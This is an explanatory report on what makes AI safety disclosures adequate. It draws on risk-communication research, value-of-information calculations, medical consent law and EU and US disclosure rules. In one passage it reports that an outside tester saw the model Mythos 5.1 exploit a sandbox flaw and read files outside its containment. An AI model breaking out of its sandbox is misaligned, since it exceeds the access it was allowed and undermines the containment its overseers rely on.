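# Communicating AI safety information to lay and expert audiences: what counts as adequate disclosure

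## What an AI safety disclosure is and who reads it

An AI safety disclosure is a statement about the risks, test results, safeguards, limits or failures of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, addressed to people outside the team that built it. Most come from developers, the companies that train AI models, but deployers (organisations that put another company's AI system to use) and public bodies publish them too. They range in length from a single line under a chat window to several hundred pages.

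Developers publish safety information partly because they have promised to. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a code agreed by the G7 group of large democracies includes a commitment to report publicly what advanced AI systems can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them. Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and also promised to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune reported on these promises because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card. Such promises mean that developers should publish something, but whether a reader can use it depends on what it covers, what form it takes and who is reading.

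### What disclosures contain

Safety information comes in five main kinds, and a single document can contain all of them. One example is the system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organisations.

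The most familiar kind of safety disclosure is the result of an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, Anthropic measured how well a version of its model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy to be informative and because its targets were simulated people. A reader given only the score would think the model had reached the threshold, and one told only that the result was inconclusive would not know how high the score was.

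A risk judgement is a conclusion based on such results and other evidence. Anthropic considered whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It found the question hard to answer with full confidence, treated the model as though the answer were yes, and judged the remaining risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible". That judgement depends on safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent a capability from causing harm. Here they include software that screens conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass that screening, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

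Limits of use cover what a system should not be used for and where it performs badly. Anthropic lists prohibited uses in a separate policy and notes in the card that output quality varies by language. Finally, incidents are things that have already gone wrong. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

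### The forms they take

The shortest form of disclosure is the disclaimer, a general warning that applies to everything a system produces. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a survey of experiments on how people respond to AI errors, includes one in which medical students saw the standard warning on OpenAI's chatbot, "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Because this warning applies equally to every answer, it doesn't help users tell a sound answer from a bad one.

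A label is usually a symbol or a few words attached to one output or product. Factuality indicators, which show how much a user should believe a particular chatbot answer, are a current example. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a study in which a representative sample of US adults saw such indicators. Participants looked at an example conversation and rated their trust in the chatbot, then rated their trust again after learning whether its answer was correct.

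A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes model cards as a source of essential, summarised information for developers, here meaning people who build products on the model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, the entries on intended usage, known limitations, acceptable usage, evaluation approach and safety policies all fit on the fifth page because they contain little information. Intended usage gets one sentence, which mentions coding and "multi-week enterprise processes". Each of the other four entries only refers readers to the card of a different model, Gemini 3 Flash.

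A system card is the longer report that a developer publishes with a major model release. Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages. Google DeepMind publishes a comparable document under another name. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about ten pages assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse alone.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its distinguishing feature is the explicit chain from claim to evidence. Anthropic's risk reports come close to this form. Each covers all of the company's models and explains how capabilities, threats and safeguards relate to one another. The most recent describes the position as of 15 July 2026. The September system card has a section of about thirty pages that gives test results for each kind of catastrophic threat and explains how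 the new model affects the risk report's assessment, so a reader who wants the whole case needs both documents.

An incident report describes a particular failure. Anthropic's card describes the sandbox episode in one sentence of the summary and about a page of the body.

How long a disclosure should be depends on who is reading it and why. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the next version of the model, tells general readers in one sentence that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is therefore open to all users. The September card has fourteen pages on cybersecurity alone. The single sentence may be enough for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it is useless to someone who has to judge whether the safeguards would hold.

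### Who reads them, and what they have to decide

| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Users | Whether to act on an answer, check it first or ask elsewhere |
| People affected who are not users, such as a job applicant whose CV an AI system ranks | Whether to object, ask for a human decision or seek redress |
| Deployers | Whether the system suits a given task, and what checks to add around it |
| Policymakers, including regulators | Whether to permit, restrict or investigate a system, and what rules to write |
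| Investors | Whether a company's price reflects the harm and legal claims its systems may bring |
| Specialists | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion |

A specialist, such as an AI safety researcher or a technical regulator, has the training to check the evidence in a disclosure. A lay reader lacks training in the field the disclosure draws on. Someone trained in another field, such as a doctor, can be a lay reader about AI.

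These readers need very different amounts of detail. The US National Research Council's influential *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) compares a private individual with the head of a regulatory agency. Both have the final say over their own decisions, but the regulator has a staff of experts and is choosing for a whole population, while the individual has no such staff and seldom wants as much detail. The report gives the example of a road sign that warns of hills and curves for the next ten miles. A driver can act on that warning, and a formal risk analysis at the roadside could make things worse.

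Not everyone wants to decide, either. *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, cites a study in which one in eight women with breast cancer wanted little or no part in decisions about chemotherapy. Handing a decision to someone trustworthy can be sensible. The National Research Council likewise says that, in politics, not every citizen has to understand every hazard, as long as people can be confident that someone who shares their interests understands it and represents them competently.

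Specialists therefore read partly on behalf of others, and even they read selectively. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ran to 319 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these cards at length, said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skipped parts of it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) again concentrated on what was new, and complained in one heading of being "gaslit" about a risk from autonomous models. Lay readers would be unlikely to raise that objection themselves.

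People who are affected by an AI system but do not use it are in the weakest position to learn about its safety. Disclaimers appear in an interface they never open, model cards are written for programmers, and system cards are written for readers who already know which model is involved. Unless the deployer tells them, they may not know that these disclosures exist.

### How researchers came to study what people need to know

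Risk communication is the study of how to give people the information they need to make sound choices about hazards. According to the FDA guide, it differs from public relations in being committed to accuracy and avoiding spin, and it covers benefits as well as risks.

The field grew out of disputes over new technologies. In the 1970s, companies promoting nuclear power and recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) approached Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists, as he described in an interview (Fleck, 2020, *Baruch Fischhoff*). The companies believed that their technology was wonderful, that people feared it only because they did not understand it, and that psychologists could correct this. The psychologists found that almost everything the public needed to know could be explained in terms people understood, but that communicators had to listen to the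 public first and then test drafts on them to find those terms.

Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, described the next two decades as a series of beliefs that each begin with "all we have to do". Technical experts first thought they only had to get the numbers right, and saw no reason to talk to the public. When a hazard later became a public issue, their silence looked suspicious. They then released the numbers largely as analysts had produced them, and people who could not follow them suspected the experts of being deliberately obscure. Explaining the numbers was an improvement, but it created new problems. Audiences used to confident experts could mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for evasion, and experts tended to explain everything, which left readers to guess which facts mattered.

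In the next stage, promoters argued that a new risk was no greater than one people already ran. Fischhoff pointed out that such comparisons prove little, because people reasonably accept large risks for large benefits and refuse small risks that bring them nothing. The best-known guide to these comparisons carried repeated warnings, in capitals, that using its data this way could damage the user's credibility. Later stages added information about benefits, then respectful treatment, then partnership with the public. Neeley (2013), in *The Science of Science Communication*, explained the last two stages by noting that people fear that those who disrespect them will also exclude them from the decision, and that disputes about a risk are often about how the decision was made.

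Fischhoff offered this as a personal and speculative history, and stressed that each stage builds on the earlier ones, so a partner still needs correct numbers. Experts and laypeople could agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year and still disagree about how risky it was. This early finding casts doubt on the idea that the public only needed educating. Laypeople may have given more weight to the chance of a catastrophe, in which case teaching them about average deaths would not have closed the gap. Researchers turned instead to the decisions people face, what they already believe, and the few facts that could change their choice.

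### Persuading readers and serving their choices

The companies that approached Fischhoff wanted a particular response. The FDA guide calls this kind of communication persuasive because it encourages a behaviour the communicator wants, such as giving up smoking or leaving a flood zone. Non-persuasive communication helps people make their own choice where reasonable people could choose differently. Persuasion can be appropriate. During a recall of contaminated eggs, the FDA's only message was not to eat them, and nobody needed a balanced account of the pros and cons. Men choosing a treatment after a worrying prostate test, however, had no option known to be best, so the right choice depended on what each man valued.

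The two aims need different measures of success. The National Research Council observes that an anti-drug campaign featuring athletes succeeds if it keeps teenagers off drugs, even if they learn nothing about heroin. A change in behaviour cannot show that a choice was informed, because a fully informed person may still decide to smoke or go skydiving.

Campaigning about AI risk is a clear case of persuasion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to learn which would move the public to demand regulation. Messages about risks to jobs and to children mobilised people most, while those about human extinction came last in every demographic group. This ranking is useful to a campaigner, but it doesn't show which risk is larger or which facts a parent or an employer would need to make a decision.

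Trippenbach and colleagues' treatment of a chatbot-related suicide shows more plainly how a campaign differs from a disclosure. They note that vivid stories lead people to think such events are more common than they may be, and they recommend stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". Vividness helps a campaign, but a disclosure written to help a parent make their own choice would have to include the best available estimate of frequency, or state that nobody has one. The campaigners are open about their purpose, and listeners in public debate expect advocacy and can allow for it.

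Persuasion presented as information is more troublesome, and developers have an obvious motive for it. *Problems of Risk Communication*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, describes how American blood banks, anxious to keep their donors, told the public until 1982 that the blood supply was "safe". All anyone knew was that the risk of AIDS from transfusions had not yet been convincingly demonstrated. More careful communicators report what they looked for and what they found, as Anthropic did when it wrote that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of overtly malicious actions by Mythos 5.1.

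A system card reports evidence about a model and also justifies the developer's decision to release it. The National Research Council saw the same tension in regulators' documents that had to both summarise the evidence for a rule and defend the rule. Such documents can't be completely neutral anyway, because choosing which risks to study and how to measure them reflects values.

Most AI safety disclosures inform a choice that belongs to the reader. Whether to let a chatbot draft a contract depends on how much a mistake would harm the person who signs it, which the developer does not know. In some cases the developer has good reason to press for one response, such as when it urges deployers to stop using a version with a dangerous flaw. Otherwise, whether a disclosure is adequate depends mainly on whether readers can find, understand and use the information they need for their own decision.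 An adequate disclosure can lead a well-informed reader to turn the product down.

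## Three tests of an adequate disclosure

Baruch Fischhoff turned this idea into a working definition in his chapter of the FDA guide. A communication is adequate if it meets all three of these conditions: it contains the information people need for effective decisions, they can get to that information, and they can understand it. A system card that gives a vital test result on page 180 meets the first condition but fails the second for a deployer who stops reading on page 20. A one-line warning under every answer reaches all users but contains almost none of the information they need.

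Fischhoff attached a standard to each condition. The materiality standard governs content, and requires a communication to include "any information that might affect a significant fraction of users' choices". The proximity standard governs access, and requires a communication to put most users "within X degrees of separation" of the information they need, given how they normally look for it. Someone who sees a warning on a product is closer to the information than someone who hears it from a doctor who read it in a letter. The comprehensibility standard requires that "most users can extract enough information to make sound choices".

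*The Adequacy of Class Label Communication* (Fischhoff, 2011), a set of conference slides, calls standards like these performance standards. They specify an outcome and leave the method open, whereas a technical standard specifies a procedure. A rule that every model card must have a heading for known limitations would be a technical standard, and the Gemini 3.5 Flash card would satisfy it with only a cross-reference.

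Researchers can measure what share of users a disclosure serves, but somebody has to decide whether "most" or a "significant fraction" is enough. If 97% of a chatbot's 100 million users understand a warning, three million do not. The FDA guide leaves such decisions to policymakers, who also have to decide whether to count everyone equally. An agency with little money might hand-deliver notices about unsafe tap water to people with weak immune systems instead of mailing them to everyone else. Similarly, a company might judge its chatbot's warnings mainly by how well they serve teenagers in distress, even if most users are adults asking about recipes. Counting every user equally is also a policy choice, so a developer that calls its disclosure adequate should say which readers it had in mind and how many it expects to leave uninformed.

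### Custom and materiality in medical consent

The materiality standard comes from the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to tell patients about a treatment's risks and alternatives. American states differ on how much doctors must disclose. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what similarly skilled doctors customarily would in the same situation. Under the materiality standard, a jury decides whether a reasonable patient would have considered the information significant. According to LSU Law, a Louisiana State University site, doctors had always talked to patients but objected to courts intruding on what they said. The professional standard limits that intrusion by deferring to doctors' customs.

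Industry custom is a weak standard for judging AI disclosure. If a court judged developers by what other developers publish, an industry that disclosed little would meet the standard. There may also be no settled custom, since AI developers have published system cards for only a few years. In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), the most influential American ruling against the professional standard, the court questioned whether doctors had a custom of disclosure.

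Merz (1991), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine*, used court records to look for the practical difference between the two standards. The study drew on 228 published decisions, mostly appeals, and on summaries of 187 trials from 1986 to mid-1989. Patients won about 26% of trials under the materiality standard and about 32% under the professional one. The gap is small enough to be chance, though one might expect patients to win more often under materiality if it demands more of doctors. The data did not support one explanation Merz considered, that lawyers were bringing only their stronger cases under the professional standard.

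Juries did seem to respond to different things under the two standards. When they judged materiality, patients were more likely to win if their type of injury usually attracts a large award. Under the professional standard, severity made no detectable difference at trial, and the best predictor was whether the doctor claimed to have disclosed the risk. In the published decisions, the frequency of a risk had no detectable effect, though fewer than 100 decisions stated it. Merz also cites earlier research in which doctors tended to mention common risks and omit rare ones, even when those were severe.

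This evidence is limited, because a verdict for the doctor may mean that the doctor disclosed the risk, or that the patient would have agreed to the treatment anyway. Still, it suggests that professionals and laypeople would choose different risks to disclose from the same facts. AI developers may have a similar bias, because benchmarks measure frequent failures well, while a reader may care more about a rare failure that would ruin them.

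Merz found no clear line between the risks that doctors must disclose and those they can leave out, so a doctor who wants to be certain of avoiding liability has to list them all. One medical society counted 156 known risks for a laminectomy, a type of back surgery. California's Supreme Court named ten risks of drawing blood, including death, and said there were more. Merz expected lists like these to impair patients' choices. AI developers who worry about lawsuits are similarly tempted to publish everything and leave readers to work out which information matters.

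Louisiana tried to define adequate disclosure with a fixed statutory list of risks, which includes death, brain damage, paralysis and disfiguring scars. Its courts have accepted consent forms that simply repeat the list. This makes compliance easy but doesn't tell patients which of these harms their own operation is likely to cause.

Another part of consent law is more helpful. In most states, patients who sue over an undisclosed risk must show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if told about it. If the missing fact would not have changed the decision, the doctor is not liable. Decision theorists use much the same comparison to calculate what a fact is worth.

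### How much a fact is worth

The value of information is how much better a person can expect to choose by learning a fact before deciding:

value of information = expected result of the best choice after learning the fact − expected result of the best choice without it

In symbols, let a be the action a person takes, x what the fact might turn out to be, and U how good the result is for that person. Then:

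VOI = Eₓ[ maxₐ E(U | a, x) ] − maxₐ E(U | a)

The first term is the average result of taking the best action for each thing the person might learn, weighted by how likely each is. *How decision analysis can further nanoinformatics*, which applies the method to research on nanomaterials, points out that a choice made with the information is on average at least as good as one made without it. A perfectly rational person can ignore a useless fact, but real readers have limited attention, so an immaterial fact can do harm by distracting them from a material one.

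In an invented example, asking a health chatbot a question gives a user 1 unit of benefit, and a harmful error does 50 units of harm. If a share p of the answers contain a harmful error, each question is worth 1 − 50p on average, so the break-even error rate is 2%. A user who believes the rate is 1% expects to gain 0.5 units per question and keeps asking. If the true rate is 3%, that user loses 0.5 units per question on average and should stop on learning the true rate.

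The same fact doesn't change the decision for someone who would lose only 20 units from an error, because the chatbot is still worth using at a 3% error rate. Nor does it for someone who would lose 200, who should already have avoided using it at 1%.

| Cost of a harmful error | Break-even error rate | Expected result at 1% | Expected result at 3% | What the user should do on learning the rate is 3% |
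|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | +0.8 | +0.4 | Carry on |
| 50 | 2% | +0.5 | −0.5 | Stop |
| 200 | 0.5% | −1 | −5 | Continue to stay away |

With these numbers, the 3% figure is material to users whose loss would be between about 33 and 100 units. Whether it belongs in the disclosure depends on how many users fall in that range. To work this out, a developer needs to know not only the test result but also what people use the chatbot for and what they currently believe.

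The full formula also accounts for how sure the user is of the rate. Suppose the user with a cost of 50 thinks there is a one in four chance that the rate is 3%, and that otherwise it is 1%. The average is 1.5%, which makes asking a question worth 0.25 units, so without more information the user would ask. A user who could find out the rate first would ask only if it was 1%, and could expect to gain 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 units. The information is therefore worth 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 units per question.

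A user who is certain that the rate is 1% would calculate that looking it up has zero value, and so would have no reason to do it. The people who most need a fact may therefore be the last to search for it. A developer that knows the true rate can't take a lack of questions as a sign that nobody needs the answer.

An error rate is more useful when the disclosure also explains which checks work, because readers then have more ways to act on it. Suppose the same user could pay a pharmacist 0.7 units to check each answer, and the pharmacist caught every error. A checked answer would be worth 0.3 units, which is less than an unchecked answer at an error rate of 1% but better than giving up the chatbot at 3%. Learning the true rate would then improve the user's result by 0.8 units per question instead of 0.5.

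### Ranking the risks of an operation

In 1993, Merz, Fischhoff and two colleagues applied this reasoning to carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to reduce the risk of a stroke. The operation can itself cause strokes and has the usual dangers of major surgery. For each risk, the researchers estimated what share of patients should decline the operation if they knew about it. The FDA guide reproduces their results.

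| Risk | Patients who should decline if they knew of it |
|---|---|
| Death | 15% |
| Stroke | 5% |
| Facial paralysis | 3% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Lung damage | 0.9% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| Further surgery | 0.4% |
| Tracheostomy (a breathing hole cut in the neck) | 0.2% |
| Stomach or bowel upset | 0.09% |
| Broken teeth | 0.01% |

These figures come from a model of what patients ought to choose, not from records of what real patients chose. The risk of broken teeth would change the decision only for the very few patients who had little to gain from the operation. The guide concludes that, for most patients, disclosing the risks of death, stroke and facial paralysis would satisfy the materiality standard.

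The other seven risks add up to 3.5%, but that sum may understate their importance because the analysis considers each risk separately. Several small risks together could deter a patient whom none of them would deter alone. A short disclosure should at least say roughly how large the risks it omits are when combined.

Patients also need to know what happens if they refuse treatment. *The Patients' VOICE on Carotid Surgery*, a recent focus group study, cites European guidelines on the operation and says doctors should compare its risks with the risk of another stroke or similar event. Likewise, a chatbot's error rate means little until users know how often the alternative, such as a web search, would mislead them.

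The minor risks should still be available to anyone who looks for them. The guide gives transparency as a reason, and a patient who later discovers a hidden risk will wonder what else the surgeon left out. A risk that is minor for most patients can also matter a lot to a few. Merz mentions a lawsuit by a dancer who worried mainly about scarring from knee surgery and was then scarred. Broken teeth might matter as much to a professional trumpeter. Someone must also publish the omitted risks for specialists to confirm that they are minor.

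Under Oregon's consent law, as Merz describes it, the doctor explains the procedure in general terms, says that there may be risks and alternatives, and asks whether the patient wants a fuller explanation. If the patient does, the doctor must disclose all the material risks. AI developers can do something similar with layered disclosure, in which a short version links to fuller ones.

### Getting to the fact

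People can miss a material fact because they never see the document or because they can't find the fact in it. Disclosure can also come too late, as with Cryptosporidium, a parasite that gets into tap water and takes a long time to detect. According to a model described in the FDA guide, boil-water notices would not reach people with weak immune systems in time to be of any value.

In his slides, Fischhoff graded warnings about contaminated water on each test. Warnings about Cryptosporidium got a B for content, a B for clarity and an F for access, while those about E. coli got a B on all three. Better wording could not have raised the F, and the guide suggests that an agency might do better to spend the money on bottled water for vulnerable people. A job applicant who learns only after being rejected that an AI system ranked their application is in much the same position as those people.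 They can still complain, but it is too late to ask for a human to read the application before the decision.

Even people who have the right document may not find what they need in it. *Modeling methylene chloride exposure-reduction options for home paint-stripper users* (Riley et al., 2000) estimated how much of this solvent, which may cause cancer and damage the nervous system, people take in through their lungs and skin. The model used information from home users about their rooms, how much stripper they applied, how they timed the work and what precautions they took. The estimates varied a great deal with the size of the room and its doors and windows. The most effective simple precaution was to open the windows and doors and use an exhaust fan.

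According to the FDA guide, the researchers then applied the model to the labels of six products. They assumed that people follow every instruction they read, and worked out which instructions people with different reading habits would see. For people who read only the first five items, Product B's label led to the lowest exposure because those items contained much more useful advice than the first five on the other labels. People who read only the warnings, or only the directions for use, would see different advice and inhale different amounts. Small details also matter, because the fan has to blow outward and a reader who learns only that a fan helps may point it the wrong way.

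The same exercise works for model cards. A developer could watch several deployers use a card, note the first five things each of them reads, and compare these with the facts that would change their decisions. If the most important limitation is in an appendix that none of them opens, the card fails on proximity, even if it is complete.

People don't always follow the advice they read. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Risk‐Reduction Strategies for Consumer Chemical Products*, Riley, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) argued that the adequacy of a risk communication depends on its effect on behaviour. They combined the exposure model with interviews about what users believe and do.

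A later study by Cannon, Rayasam and colleagues found that Americans were still dying from methylene chloride despite label warnings and workplace standards. UCSF's *Deaths Rising in Workers Using Methylene Chloride Paint Strippers* (2021) puts the total at 85 deaths between 1980 and 2018, and reports the researchers' view that prevention should rely on safer substitutes rather than hazard warnings or protective equipment.

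A count of deaths can't show how many deaths the labels prevented, and the continuing deaths were mainly among people using the solvent at work. But even the best label doesn't remove the solvent from the product. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned shops from selling these strippers to consumers after 22 November 2019, according to *Methylene Chloride and Paint Strippers Health and Safety Recommendations for Consumers*, a guide from the US product safety regulator, CPSC. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a model can similarly describe the flaw or remove it. Describing it well can make the disclosure adequate without making the model safe enough to sell.

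### Understanding it well enough to choose

To apply the comprehensibility standard, researchers compare the choices people make after reading a disclosure with the choices that fully informed people would make. A badly written disclosure can pass if readers already know enough, or if their misunderstanding doesn't affect their choices.

The FDA guide gives an example from dietary supplements. American courts required a disclaimer saying that the FDA had not evaluated the maker's health claims, but many people misread it. Some thought the FDA disliked alternative medicine and would never approve any supplement, while others thought the product worked so well that the FDA accepted its side effects.

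This confusion appeared to do no harm to men considering saw palmetto, a herb that may relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. The one serious mistake they could make was to keep treating themselves while a grave illness went untreated, and none of the men in the study trusted the herb enough to do that for long. The same disclaimer might fail for another product. Similarly, a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes may be good enough for someone planning dinner but inadequate for someone asking about chest pain.

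Readers can also understand a number and still not apply it to themselves. Merz mentions a patient who, when told by a doctor that one operation in a hundred leads to infection, replied, "Then I'm not going to be the one." A question about the patient's own chances would have revealed this problem, but a quiz about the figure would not.

### Unknown preferences, shared risks and missing numbers

The calculations above assume that a communicator knows roughly what readers want. But readers may not know what they want, and Fischhoff warns that this is especially likely when the question is new to them. Someone about to let an AI agent manage their email for the first time has probably never considered how much harm a mistaken message to their employer would do.

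Researchers also do not agree on a scale for comparing harms. Merz used two. One was the average jury award, which was $8.1 million for quadriplegia and $0.81 million for death, so death was far from the worst outcome. The other was a quality-of-life index that Merz drew up for the same study, on which death was the worst. The choice of scale could easily change a ranking of material facts.

A developer can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation for several kinds of user, as in the table of break-even rates, and prioritizing facts that matter across a wide range of costs. It can also describe typical errors. For people who have never estimated what an error would cost them, a description may be more helpful than a percentage.

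The tests are harder to apply when the risk is to other people. One student's choice to use a chatbot for homework has practically no effect on whether a stranger uses the same model to help make a weapon, so learning about the weapon risk would not change that choice. On a narrow reading of the materiality standard, the developer could leave the risk out. But the student might want to know about it as a voter. Vaccination raises a similar problem. Herd immunity, the protection that widespread vaccination gives to people who can't have the vaccine, is material to parents who take other people's health into account, though none of the mothers in one interview study raised it unprompted.

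American right-to-know laws offer a model for such cases. They make employers and manufacturers reveal which chemicals workers and neighbours may be exposed to, and they rely on groups as well as individuals to respond, as Merz explains. A worker can resign and a family can move away, but a union or community group can press the company to reduce the exposure for everyone.

Information about catastrophic risks from AI is useful mainly for collective decisions of this sort, so the "users" in Fischhoff's definition must include regulators, voters and the people who would bear the harm. Counting the people a fact influences also becomes misleading, since a fact that changes one regulator's decision may matter more than one that changes the habits of a million users. The proximity standard changes too, because the FDA guide accepts that more separation from the source can help people who rely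 on a trusted intermediary.

Some risks have no reliable estimate of how likely they are. A few American courts have let juries treat a medical risk as material simply because doctors knew of it, without any figure for its frequency. Merz questioned whether telling patients that something might happen, without saying how likely it is, could help them make a reasonable decision.

Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) that experts should state their best judgement as a probability even when they have no frequency to base it on. In October 2005 he and his colleagues asked specialists how likely it was that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said about 10%, and a minority gave higher figures. Technology experts, who were laypeople on this subject, also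 gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspected they had noticed the health experts' concern and assumed the probability must be high. The health experts had reason to worry even at 10%, because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of those who caught it. Yet the 10% estimate appeared nowhere in the extensive news coverage.

A rough judgement may be enough, because the reader often only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even rate. If every expert thinks a chatbot makes harmful errors more than 5% of the time, the user who would lose 50 units can stop using it without waiting for a better estimate. If the experts' judgements range from 0.1% to 10%, the disclosure should give that range so the user knows the question is still open. A regulator can't make this comparison from Anthropic's description of a remaining risk of catastrophe as "low, but still not negligible",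 because two readers could take it to mean very different probabilities.

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) found no systematic research on what people do when they learn that experts are unsure of the facts. It describes an experiment in which students imagined being offered a holiday package. Those who did not yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew their result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Waiting is a reasonable response to an unknown risk if the delay does little harm and an answer is expected. A developer that can't yet estimate a risk can therefore help readers by saying what further tests it plans and when it expects the results.

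## What the law accepts as enough

A developer can comply with the main AI disclosure laws in Europe and the United States without showing that anyone understood what it disclosed. These laws mostly specify who must receive which information, and by when. Some require the information to be clear, but none requires developers to test it on readers.

### Instructions for deployers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Fischhoff's three tests in Article 13, which covers high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in products that already have their own safety rules, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to give deployers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and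 "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers".

The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and explain how people should oversee the system. An employer could use this information to decide whether someone should reread the applications that the system ranks lowest. But the provider must report how well the system works for particular groups only "when appropriate", so an employer who wants to know whether it treats older applicants unfairly may have to ask the provider.

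Article 13 also sets a performance standard, because deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. It doesn't specify what share of deployers must be able to do this, or how a provider should measure that share. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems before putting them on the market, so the company that wrote the instructions is the first to judge whether they are comprehensible. EU medicines law is stricter because it requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect the results of consulting the kind of patients who will read it.

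Article 13 does not bind providers yet, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the article will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Article 26, which is also postponed, will require employers to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them, but employers won't have to pass on the accuracy figures they received.

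### Companies that build on a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. Article 53 requires the model's developer to give those companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The only document the developer must publish under Article 53 is a summary of the training content. This may help an author whose books are in the training data, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves.

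Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk", meaning harm from them could spread widely. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of these models. They need to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive parts.

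The duties in both articles began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under these duties, developers give most of the safety evidence to a single specialist reader, the AI Office. Researchers elsewhere depend on what developers choose to publish or what other laws require them to publish.

### People who encounter an AI system

Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects people who may not realise that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to deepfakes or to systems that try to recognise their emotions. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it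 or taken editorial control. Providers need not disclose that a chatbot is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the information must be clear and distinguishable, meet accessibility requirements and reach people by their first interaction or exposure. This strict rule on access suits people who would never open a model card.

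The disclosure contains little information, however. A user who asks a chatbot about chest pain learns that the answer comes from a machine, but not how often such answers are wrong. A user who already knew it was a machine learns nothing that could change their decision.

### What American developers must publish

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of three state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned from academics. The report recommended that the state "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish information about their systems and outsiders should be able to check it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the resulting bill as "very light-touch".

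AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, sets out who must publish what. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a developer releases one, it must publish a transparency report that gives:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
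- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

The list includes no test results or known weaknesses. The single sentence on intended usage in Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash card might be enough for that part of the list.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in their transparency reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce such risks. A system card can serve as the transparency report, but it must appear no later than the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any such document. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would risk a penalty.

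SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. A parent who wants to know how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager won't find that in the summaries the act requires, though a developer may choose to publish it.

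New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a version that the state rewrote in early 2026 to follow SB 53 closely. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, however, large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas SB 53 only requires them to describe their approach. New York also created an office to run the scheme. This office may add publication requirements by regulation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, so it could demand better disclosures without a new statute.

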